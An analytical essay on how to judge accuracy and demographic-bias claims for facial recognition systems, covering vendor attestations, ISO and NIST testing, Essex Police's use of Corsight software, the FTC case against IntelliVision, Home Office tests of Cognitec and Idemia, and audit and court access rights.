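Most buyers of biometric systems get an attestation, which is a signed or published statement that a product has some property or that somebody tested it. They don't get a cryptographic proof or a chance to rerun a test. To judge what an attestation proves about accuracy, a buyer needs to know who ran the test, whether the vendor could have hidden a bad result, and whether the product had to meet a minimum standard. The table ranks five common kinds of attestation by these criteria, strongest first.

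| Attestation | What stands behind it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A quoted NIST score that the buyer has looked up | A large test by a body that also publishes bad results | The tested version may not be the one on sale |
| Certification against a standard with a pass mark | An approved laboratory and a minimum performance | The pass mark may suit a different use |
| A laboratory report that the vendor paid for | The laboratory's method and reputation | The vendor can choose the conditions and withhold a bad report |
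| A management-system certificate | An auditor's check of how the company works | It contains no error rate |
| A marketing claim | The vendor's word, and the law on false advertising | There may have been no test |

The order of the top two kinds of evidence can change with the use. For a phone that unlocks by face, a certificate for phone logins is better evidence than a NIST score on mugshots.

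NIST publishes error rates for face recognition software and leaves buyers to decide whether those rates are good enough, so a good NIST score is not a certificate. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) includes a disclaimer that naming a product implies no recommendation or endorsement.

### What the standards cover

ISO/IEC 19795 is a family of standards on measuring biometric accuracy. Part 1 covers how to plan a test, count errors and report them. It sets no maximum error rate, so a test can follow the standard even if the product fails half the time. Jennings wrote that Corsight's algorithm "passed" Part 1 in 2025. Since Part 1 has no pass mark, he may have meant that the National Physical Laboratory's test followed the standard. Part 10, from 2024, covers differences between demographic groups. It calls for reporting differences and ratios in the error rates but prescribes no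 single fairness score, as *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) explains.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a photograph, a mask or an artificial finger. The tester reports what share of each kind of attack succeeded and what share of genuine users the product mistook for attackers. This standard has no pass mark either, though some laboratories set their own. If a laboratory tries 150 printed photographs and none succeeds, the success rate for photographs could still be as high as 2% by the rule of three, and the test doesn't measure how well masks would work.

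The FIDO Alliance's certification has pass marks for both ordinary errors and attacks with fakes, but it is meant for logins, not searches. Suppose a product only just met the limit of 1 false match in 10,000, and a police force used it at the same setting with a watchlist of 2,000. About 18% of passers-by would set off a false alert.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and reviews. The auditor examines the organisation and does not measure the software's error rate, so a company can have excellent procedures and still sell software that misses half the people on a watchlist. Jennings lists as evidence that "the Corsight software" gained ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in March 2025, seven months after Essex Police began using it.

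Jennings also lists an assessment service from BSI, the British standards body, and names four standards that its tests include. One of them is about processing medical images for 3D printing, so the list probably describes what BSI offers customers in general. Jennings gives no results from the tests.

### What Corsight gave Essex Police

During procurement, Essex Police asked their supplier for any independent tests of bias. Corsight provided 2022 results from NIST and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

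The NIST results were for the algorithm Corsight_003. NIST set the threshold so that White men had a false match rate (FMR) of 0.0010, or 1 in 1,000. At that threshold, the rate was 0.0007 for Black men, 0.0005 for White women and 0.0011 for Black women. Corsight subtracted the lowest rate from the highest and called the result, 0.0006, its "bias differential". Corsight said this was the lowest differential of any algorithm NIST had tested.

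The same two rates show that the software was 2.2 times as likely to confuse two Black women as two White women. (NIST's figures are rounded, so the true ratio could be between 1.9 and 2.6.) The ratio is more informative than the difference, because the difference shrinks whenever all the rates fall. At a stricter threshold that cut every rate to a tenth, the "bias differential" would be 0.00006, but the ratio would still be 2.2.

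In May 2025, Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* reported that NIST's website had nothing to support the 0.0006 figure or the claim to be lowest. On NIST's measure, the ratio between the highest and lowest group rates, Corsight scored 113 and ranked 22nd, while the best algorithm, from Idemia, scored 5. Both of Corsight's numbers could be correct, because Jennings describes a comparison of four broad groups and NIST's ratio covers 50 narrower ones. The average for all Black women can be low even if the rate is very high among older West African women, the group with the most false matches for both companies. Corsight called the article's facts "partial, manipulated and misleading" but did not say which facts it meant.

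The NIST figures also come from one-to-one comparisons. If the software treated a search as 2,000 separate comparisons at NIST's threshold, about 63% of White women and 89% of Black women walking past would trigger a false alert. A police force has to use a much stricter threshold, and the four rates do not show whether the ratio would be the same at that threshold. Grother told Computer Weekly that some developers build their searches differently, which makes the result even harder to predict.

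Jennings also does not explain how Corsight_003 relates to Apollo 4, the version the National Physical Laboratory tested later. By May 2025 Corsight had sent NIST nothing new for almost three years. ID Tech Wire's *Corsight sets bias benchmark in new NIST evaluation* reported that the company was advertising exactly equal false match rates for Black and white people, among both men and women. That cannot be true of Corsight_003 at the threshold above, so the claim must be about another version or measurement.

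### Who was Tioga?

The DHS results came from its Biometric Technology Rally in September 2022. Small groups of volunteers walked through a mock checkpoint, where four camera systems photographed them and ten matching systems tried to identify them. Defense Daily reported that 575 volunteers took part and that DHS was not releasing the vendors' names. DHS published the results under aliases.

Jennings identifies Corsight as "Tioga", an alias Corsight had already revealed, according to Biometric Update's *Vendors reveal achievements in DHS biometrics rally*. Paravision, a rival, said its own alias was "Miami". NEC claimed top rankings but declined to give its alias, so readers could not look up its scores. Aliases also let vendors see their results before deciding whether to reveal which ones are theirs.

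At least three vendors claimed to have won. Paravision (2023) called itself the only provider ranked first overall in every scenario, Griaule announced that it had taken "first position", and Corsight advertised that it was "#1" however one looked at it. The DHS said it did not know what Corsight's claim referred to, and that its rules required vendors to get its approval before making such claims.

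Most of the matching systems were nearly perfect, so there was little room to improve. All three companies reported identifying 99.8% of people with at least some of the cameras. With 575 volunteers, that means missing about one person, which is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 0.8%. The volunteers included a pair of twins, who alone could have caused an error.

The 99.8% leaves out people the cameras failed to photograph properly. When those failures were counted, the best of the 40 combinations of camera and software identified 97.4% of people, according to Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching*. Essex Police were buying cameras as well as software, so the lower figure was closer to what they needed. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that the DHS had compared how often the systems recognised people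 from different groups, not how often they matched them to the wrong person. The results were therefore no evidence that wrongful stops would be spread evenly across groups.

This kind of evidence spreads easily. Kent Police (2026) listed the same two sets of results in their own assessment, including what looks like a copied mistake. Both forces date the DHS results to July 2022, two months before the test.

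### A threshold from another company's software

In an earlier version of its assessment, Essex Police said they would set the threshold at 0.6 or above, because false positives were equitable across groups at that level. Big Brother Watch obtained the document through a freedom of information request and objected that the figure came from the National Physical Laboratory's test of NEC's software. A finding about 0.6 on NEC's scale is not evidence about 0.6 on Corsight's. The force set the threshold at 55 out of 100 instead.

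Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police did not conduct “detailed” testing of facial recognition* (2025) called the force's evidence "shaky". By January 2025 the force had not done or commissioned any "formal or detailed" testing. It had run a two-day acceptance test in July 2024 with officers of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups, and recorded no false positives at a threshold of 45. Jennings does not say how many officers took part. The National Physical Laboratory's later results, scaled to a watchlist of 2,000, would predict about one false positive in 7,500 walks past the camera at that threshold, so a small test would almost certainly have found none.

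The force did not tell Computer Weekly why it had relied on a test of another algorithm. In the February 2026 version of the assessment, Jennings explains more generally that there was no nationally agreed standard for live facial recognition and, until very recently, no approved or mandatory test, so each force had to make reasonable efforts to get test results from its supplier. That explains why the force asked Corsight for evidence, but it does not justify using NEC's threshold. Jennings also writes that the system's false positive rate is well below "the national and legal requirement", which is hard to reconcile with the lack of a national standard.

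Big Brother Watch (2026) later said that Essex Police appeared to have taken the company's claims "at face value". This is a fair description of the procurement, but a less fair one of the force's actions in 2025, when it commissioned the two independent tests.

### The case against IntelliVision

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against a vendor that makes unsupported claims, under the law on deceptive advertising. In December 2024 it announced a case against IntelliVision, a California company whose face recognition software gives people access to home security systems. The table compares the company's claims with the allegations in the FTC's *Complaint*.

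| What IntelliVision claimed | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | The company had no test to support this, and its false non-match rate was not among NIST's best 100 in December 2023 |
| "Zero gender or racial bias" | It had no test to support this, and NIST's results showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth |
| Training on millions of faces | It had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them |
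| A photo or video cannot fool the software | Its tests were too weak for such an absolute claim and did not compare demographic groups |

IntelliVision had sent algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, so any customer could have checked its accuracy claim against NIST's published results. But customers had no way to count the faces in the training data, and the allegation about their number came out of the FTC's investigation.

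IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC issued its final order in mid-January 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). For 20 years, the company may not make claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to fakes unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. The FTC's *Decision and Order* defines this as objective testing by qualified people, using methods that experts generally accept. The company must record the date, methods and results of every test, the number and source of the images and people, and anything that contradicts the results. The order includes no fine, but each later violation could cost up to $51,744, according to the FTC's settlement announcement.

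The order helps outsiders less, because IntelliVision has to show its records to the FTC on request but does not have to publish them. If the company relies on someone else's test and cannot get the full documentation, it only has to keep what is reasonably available. Without this exception it could hardly cite NIST's tests, since NIST does not release its images. But the exception also means the FTC may be unable to check the underlying data.

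The FTC did not define "bias". Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that bias could be judged by whether error rates are equal, but also by the developers' intentions or their diligence in training the software. He supported the case because IntelliVision had not said which meaning it intended and therefore had to be able to prove its claim under every reasonable one.

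### Passing on one fairness metric and failing on another

A fairness certificate depends on a definition of fairness, and the choice of definition can decide who passes. Fime, a company that tests biometric products, worked with academic partners to compare 19 fairness metrics. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* says that different metrics can lead to different conclusions, and that the right one depends on the type of bias. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reported that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias. Another paper, *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), proposes an index of how much fairness metrics disagree about a single model.

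An invented example with two products and two groups of people shows how this can happen. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel proposed one of the metrics, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate. With equal weights, it is 1 − ½(A + B), where A is the largest gap between groups in the false match rate and B the largest gap in the false non-match rate (FNMR). A score of 1 means no gap in either rate.

| | Product A | Product B |
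|---|---|---|
| FMR, first and second group | 0.001% and 0.010% | 0.010% and 0.012% |
| FNMR, first and second group | 1.0% and 1.2% | 1.0% and 4.0% |
| Ratio of the false match rates | 10 | 1.2 |
| Fairness Discrepancy Rate | 0.999 | 0.985 |
| Certificate requiring a ratio of at most 2 | Fails | Passes |
| Certificate requiring a rate of at least 0.99 | Passes | Fails |

False matches hardly affect the Fairness Discrepancy Rate here because they are so much rarer than false non-matches. Product A would still qualify for the second certificate if its false match rate were 100 times as high in one group as in the other. For a police watchlist, where a false match can lead to a wrongful stop, the ratio is the better test. For a phone login, product B's users would have more reason to complain, because it wrongly rejects one group four times as often as the other.

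Using a separate threshold for each group can also make a product look fairer than it is. Suppose one group's scores, for both strangers and genuine pairs, are all 10 points higher than another's. If the tester gives each group its own threshold, the error rates will be identical. But a street camera applies one threshold to everyone, so the first group will get more false matches. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes results from separate thresholds as overly optimistic about fairness and notes that ISO/IEC 19795-10 recommends a single threshold.

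Some testers call a product fair if they find no statistically significant difference between groups, as the National Physical Laboratory did with Corsight's software at threshold 55. This rule makes small tests easier to pass. If 5 of 1,000 people in one group and 1 of 1,000 in another set off a false alert, the difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.2). With ten times as many people and the same rates, the difference would be highly significant. A certificate that uses this rule should also state how large a difference the test could have detected.

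### Are attestations worth having?

Attestations are useful mainly because they are cheap and each can serve many buyers. The Cambridge test needed 188 actors. If each of the 43 territorial police forces in England and Wales ran its own test of that size, they would need about 8,000 actors in total, and would have to repeat the tests after every software update. One good test of a named version could serve all of them, leaving each force to check its own cameras and watchlist pictures. Fime similarly argues that the lack of common standards holds the industry back (Biometric Update's *Testing standards and biometrics certification needed to combat fragmentation, Fime argues*). Fime sells testing, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion, but the argument about cost is sound.

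A written claim also creates liability. Essex Police told Computer Weekly that their contract required the supplier to ensure sufficient testing. If Corsight had also guaranteed a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of at least 85% in street conditions, the Cambridge result would have given the force grounds for a complaint. A claim to be among the most "fair-performing systems tested" gives the force much weaker grounds. Even precise claims can go unpunished for years, though. IntelliVision had advertised its software for about six years before the FTC announced its case.

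Others can check an attestation only if the vendor or laboratory includes the details in the table. The last column shows how much of this information Jennings's assessment gives for the NIST figures.

| Detail | What the attestation should state | The NIST figures for Corsight |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The software tested, with a checksum, and whether it is the one on sale | Corsight_003, with no link to the live product |
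| Settings | The task, threshold and watchlist size | One false match in 1,000 for White men |
| Data | The kind of images and where they came from | Not given |
| Sample size | The number of people and comparisons in each group | Not given |
| Tester | Who ran the test and who paid for it | NIST, with the figures passed on by Corsight |
| Date | When the test took place | 2022 |
| Expiry | A fixed date, or the next change to the model if that comes first | None |

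The FTC's list of records for IntelliVision would fill several of the gaps, but it does not expressly mention the software version, the threshold or an expiry date. Secure hardware could add the version and settings to a signed record automatically, but the expiry date has to be a matter of judgement. Singal reported that the leaders in NIST's one-to-one test had changed again by September 2026, so claims about rank should probably expire soonest. A measured error rate should stop counting as evidence about the product once the vendor changes the model.

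## What do officially authorised audits add?

A buyer who reads an attestation sees only what the vendor or laboratory chose to include. But an auditor authorised by the system's owner, a regulator or a court may be able to run the version that the police use, search real custody photographs and read internal records, without breaching the vendor's terms or a law against hacking.

In return, whoever grants the access often decides what the audit covers and when the public hears about it. Other teams rarely get the same access, so they usually cannot repeat the audit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called an earlier test by the National Physical Laboratory "a snapshot of a single version of a single system", according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The laboratory has since tested two more algorithms for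 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, which published the results in December 2025.

### Testing the software police already used

The first algorithm, from the German company Cognitec, searches the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. Police use it when they have a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a security camera or a doorbell. This is called retrospective facial recognition because it works on stored pictures instead of a live crowd. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces make about 25,000 such searches a month. A trained operator checks the results and passes any likely match to an investigating officer.

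The laboratory tested version 5.5, the one in use. It searched a database of nearly 180,000 custody photographs for the same 401 volunteers as in its test of Corsight's software, this time using still photographs. The volunteer's own portrait was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91%.

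The testers had some influence on that figure. For 28 pictures whose first results looked anomalous, they used the product's option to mark the position of the eyes by hand. If all 28 had otherwise been misses, the rate would have been about 99.1%. A second laboratory would need to know which pictures these were.

Without a threshold, the software returns somebody in every search, even if the person being searched for is not in the database. The table shows the results when the laboratory applied a threshold.

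| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR, everyone | Asian people | Black women | Black men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% |

At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for White women. Newspapers repeated this ratio, but it is imprecise because it depends on a single search. The rate for all 168 White volunteers was 0.04%, with a standard error of 0.04 points. A standard error as large as the rate means that one volunteer accounts for all the false positives, and the rate is so low that only one search can have produced them. If there had been two such searches, the ratio would have been about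 50. At 0.70 the ratio is only about 5, but the gap between the two groups, which matters more to the people affected, is 57 percentage points, up from 10 at 0.80.

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, refused to say which threshold the police use. But the Home Office wrote that at the threshold used in operations, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office described these differences as arising in "a limited set of circumstances".

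The test used sharp photographs of volunteers, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while real searches may use security camera pictures, which can be blurred or taken from above. The real database is also about 106 times as large as the test's. If false positives grow with database size as they would for independent comparisons, the 0.2% at threshold 0.85 becomes about 19%. Poor pictures could reduce that figure by lowering strangers' scores, but they would also make the system miss correct matches.

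A false positive in a retrospective search mainly harms the person whose custody photograph the software returns. The laboratory therefore used arrest numbers to estimate who these people would be if the police searched for the same mix of people as they arrest. Black women would be 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the wrongly returned top candidates at threshold 0.70. White men would be 69% of the people searched for but 29% of the wrong candidates. The test database had equal numbers of each group, unlike the real one, so the true imbalance is probably different.

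The laboratory tested only the algorithm. It did not test whether operators and investigators catch the algorithm's mistakes, although that check is the safeguard the Home Office relies on.

### The replacement that made no mistakes

The second algorithm, from the French company Idemia, is meant for a new national service. The laboratory ran it on the same photographs, using a script that Idemia supplied. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that every genuine match scored at least 3981 and no stranger scored above 3051. At any threshold between those scores, the software found everyone who was in the database and returned no matches for people who were not.

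The true error rate may be above zero even though there were no errors in 3,914 searches, and the published thresholds allow a rough estimate. The false positive rate was 10% at a threshold of 1860, 5% at 2010, 2% at 2212 and 1% at 2343, so it halved about every 145 points. If that continued, a threshold of 3500 would give one false positive in about 25,000 searches of the test database, or one in about 240 searches of a database with 19 million photographs. That would be far better than Cognitec's software, but it could still mean around 100 wrong candidates a month at the current number of searches.

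The groups also differed much less. At an overall false positive rate of 10%, the rate for Black women was twice the rate for White women, whereas Cognitec's software had a twelvefold difference at a similar overall rate. This comparison is unusually direct because both programs searched for the same people in almost the same database.

But the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) overstated the result in November 2026 when it called the new algorithm "highly accurate and without bias". On good photographs, the laboratory found no differences at thresholds between 3052 and 3981, but at a threshold of 7727 the software recognised 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women, a statistically significant difference. Blurred pictures could lower the scores for true matches until they overlap with those for strangers, and then no threshold would be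 free of errors. The laboratory warned that the police might have to adjust the threshold to the quality of their pictures.

The police are also free to choose a different threshold. In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the Home Secretary to ask whether forces had to keep to the settings without significant bias (*Facial Recognition Technology*, 2026). Six days later, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, told Parliament that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds. A chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, weighing fairness against the need to find true matches.

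### Who knew about the bias, and when?

The results took a long time to reach the public. Most of the dates below come from answers to Parliament by two ministers, Jones (*Police*, 2026) and Hanson (*Biometrics*, 2025). The September 2024 entry comes from *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, who obtained documents from the police chiefs' council.

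| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The Home Office agreed the contracts and received the first findings of possible bias |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learned of the bias and then raised the threshold, but reversed the decision a month later |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers learned of the bias |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivered its final report |
| October 2025 | The laboratory updated the report for publication |
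| Late November 2025 | The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office published both reports |

The regulator therefore found out roughly 20 months after the Home Office did. Emily Keaney, its deputy commissioner, called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), because her office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Hanson's answer is correct that the Home Office briefed the regulator before publication, but by Keaney's account it did so only about a week before.

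Police chiefs lowered the threshold again because forces complained of too few leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council accepted in its documents that the higher threshold had also greatly reduced the bias.

Those two percentages don't show whether the lost leads were correct. If 15% of searches were for somebody in the database, and the higher threshold still found nearly all of them, then almost everything it removed was a false match. If 56% were, and blurred pictures pushed most of the correct matches below the new threshold, then it removed mostly correct matches. Only the police had the records to find out which was closer to the truth, by rerunning old searches in which they had later confirmed the suspect's identity.

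The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches and whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors reported on 11 November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's article, says the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That is higher than the earlier 56%, but the two figures may not cover the same searches.

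Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's account, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed other evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Users also searched with blurred pictures and pictures of several people. So the human check, which the laboratory had left out of its test, does not always work. The inspectors could discover this because they had access to the forces, but even authorised access is of limited use if the police keep poor records. Computer Weekly reported that an official review in 2025 found that Police Scotland did not collect specific data to assess how effective its retrospective searches were.

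Cognitec's software was still the national system in November 2026. The Home Office said forces could start adopting the new algorithm in 2027, about three years after the first findings. It also promised a law requiring independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology.

### What did the Information Commissioner check in Essex?

A regulator's audit checks whether an organisation follows the law, not how often its software is wrong. The ICO (2025) began a series of police audits with South Wales and Gwent, seeking firm assurances that forces governed their deployments properly and used personal information lawfully. When it published that first audit in August 2025, the ICO still did not know about the bias, although the Home Office had received the final report on Cognitec four months earlier.

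The ICO audited Essex Police in November 2025. The force had not used its live cameras since August, so there was no deployment to observe. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (ICO, 2026) reports good practice and areas for improvement in the audits of Essex and Leicestershire. Computer Weekly reported that, according to the audit document, Essex Police could not use the cameras again until they had reduced the accuracy and bias risks they had identified.

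The auditors did not measure TPIR or FPIR themselves, so the audit could not settle the disagreement between the two tests of Corsight's software. As with a management-system certificate, a police force could satisfy the auditors with inaccurate software, or fall short with highly accurate software because it kept custody photographs too long.

The compliance audit is still useful because an accuracy test can't show whether anyone acts on the results. Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026) reports that the regulator had audited five forces by August 2026 and found better compliance in live than in retrospective use of facial recognition. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* describes the overall picture as mixed.

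### Can a court force a system open?

British police commission accuracy tests partly because of a court case. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's trials of live facial recognition with NEC's software. The Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that the force had, among other failings, breached its equality duty by never trying to find out, through its own tests or independent ones, whether the software was unacceptably biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased.

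NEC had declined to disclose its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges called this understandable but held that it did not excuse the force, which could not delegate its duty to a supplier. They also rejected the argument that an officer's check of each alert was enough, because people also misidentify faces. The force's own statistics could not settle the question, because it had deleted the data of everyone who did not trigger an alert.

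*Bridges* gives a police force a reason to demand evidence from its supplier or to pay for an independent test, but it gives outsiders no right to inspect anything. Jones (2025), in *Police*, explained that the Home Office commissioned the Cognitec test so that forces could assure themselves they were meeting this duty. The duty applies only to public bodies and others carrying out public functions, so a shop that uses face recognition to spot thieves is not under the same pressure.

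A defendant in a US criminal case can ask for access. *State v. Arteaga*, decided by a New Jersey appeals court in June 2023, concerned an armed robbery. Investigators had sent a security camera image to the New York police, whose search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked out his photograph.

The defence asked for details of the search, including:

- the software's maker, version, source code and error rates, and its results in NIST's tests
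- the original picture and any edited copies
- the other candidates, with their ranks and scores
- the analyst's report and training.

The trial judge refused to order disclosure, but the appeals court ordered it because the reliability of the search was relevant to Arteaga's guilt or innocence. A judge can protect trade secrets by restricting who may see the material and what they may do with it.

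For one defendant, the list of candidates may be more useful than the source code. If the software gave Arteaga a score of 0.81 and a stranger 0.80, a jury would probably trust the match less than if the stranger had scored 0.40. But only one defence team gets this kind of access, often under a secrecy order, and it doesn't produce an error rate. Courts in other states also don't have to follow the decision.

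### What can regulators demand under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act gives regulators a more general right of access. Most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometrics are high-risk under the Act, but verification systems, such as phone logins, are not. Under Article 74, the national authority that supervises a high-risk system can get full access to its documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it, where this is relevant and necessary for the authority's work. The developer may provide the data through a remote connection instead of handing over a copy.

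Source code is harder to get, because the authority must give reasons and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system complies. It must also have exhausted tests based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can also ask for documentation. If the documentation isn't enough to establish whether a system has violated those rights, they can ask the supervising authority to organise a test.

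These powers come with a duty of confidentiality, so a regulator could reproduce a vendor's result without letting anyone else do so. Police forces and border agencies also register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU's database that the public cannot see.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the group that includes biometrics. As of December 2026, a regulator that wants to inspect such a system therefore has to rely mostly on other laws, such as data protection law. The Act doesn't apply to police forces in Britain.

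### Who else should get access?

Companies could reduce the risks that outside researchers take when they test commercial services. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make a legal promise not to sue good-faith researchers and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts, or at least to give them a fair appeal. The proposal was written for generative AI, such as chatbots, but it would suit cloud face-matching services equally well. It wouldn't help with closed police systems like the one in Essex.

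One objection to protecting researchers is that attackers would pose as them. Longpre and colleagues replied that researchers would keep the protection only if they followed the company's rules for disclosing flaws and respected privacy. Universities or other trusted bodies could also vet researchers in advance, so that the company does not choose its own critics.

The security objection is stronger for some biometric tests than for others. A description of a mask that opens a bank's door is useful to a burglar, so delaying publication until the vendor has fixed the flaw is reasonable. Knowing that software confuses one pair of strangers in 10,000 is much less useful, because a burglar still has to find someone who looks like the customer. Vendors' worries about trade secrets are also weaker for error rates than for source code or training data, because competitors cannot rebuild a program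 from the error rates NIST publishes.

Governments could accredit independent auditors and require vendors and police forces to give them access. Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho proposed an oversight board for this purpose in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), modelled partly on the supervision of financial auditors. An accredited auditor could see police data that no force would give to an anonymous researcher.

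Accreditation doesn't make auditors independent if the organisation they examine chooses and pays them. Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, said that police in England and Wales are "really just marking their own homework" on accuracy, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. His criticism is too harsh on the National Physical Laboratory, which reported results that embarrassed its client, although the client decided when to publish them.

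Evidence from pollution audits suggests that it matters who pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. A biometric regulator could copy this by collecting a fee from vendors and choosing the laboratory itself.

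Accreditation could also exclude useful critics. Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student when she began the work behind Gender Shades, and the ACLU is a campaign group. Either might have been refused accreditation, so accredited audits should supplement a safe harbour instead of replacing it.

Under the Home Office's proposed law, each system could still be tested more than once. The laboratory's volunteers consented to further evaluations of facial recognition for policing, so a second laboratory could probably rerun the Cognitec and Idemia tests without recruiting new volunteers. It would need working copies of both programs and the Metropolitan Police's permission to use the custody photographs.
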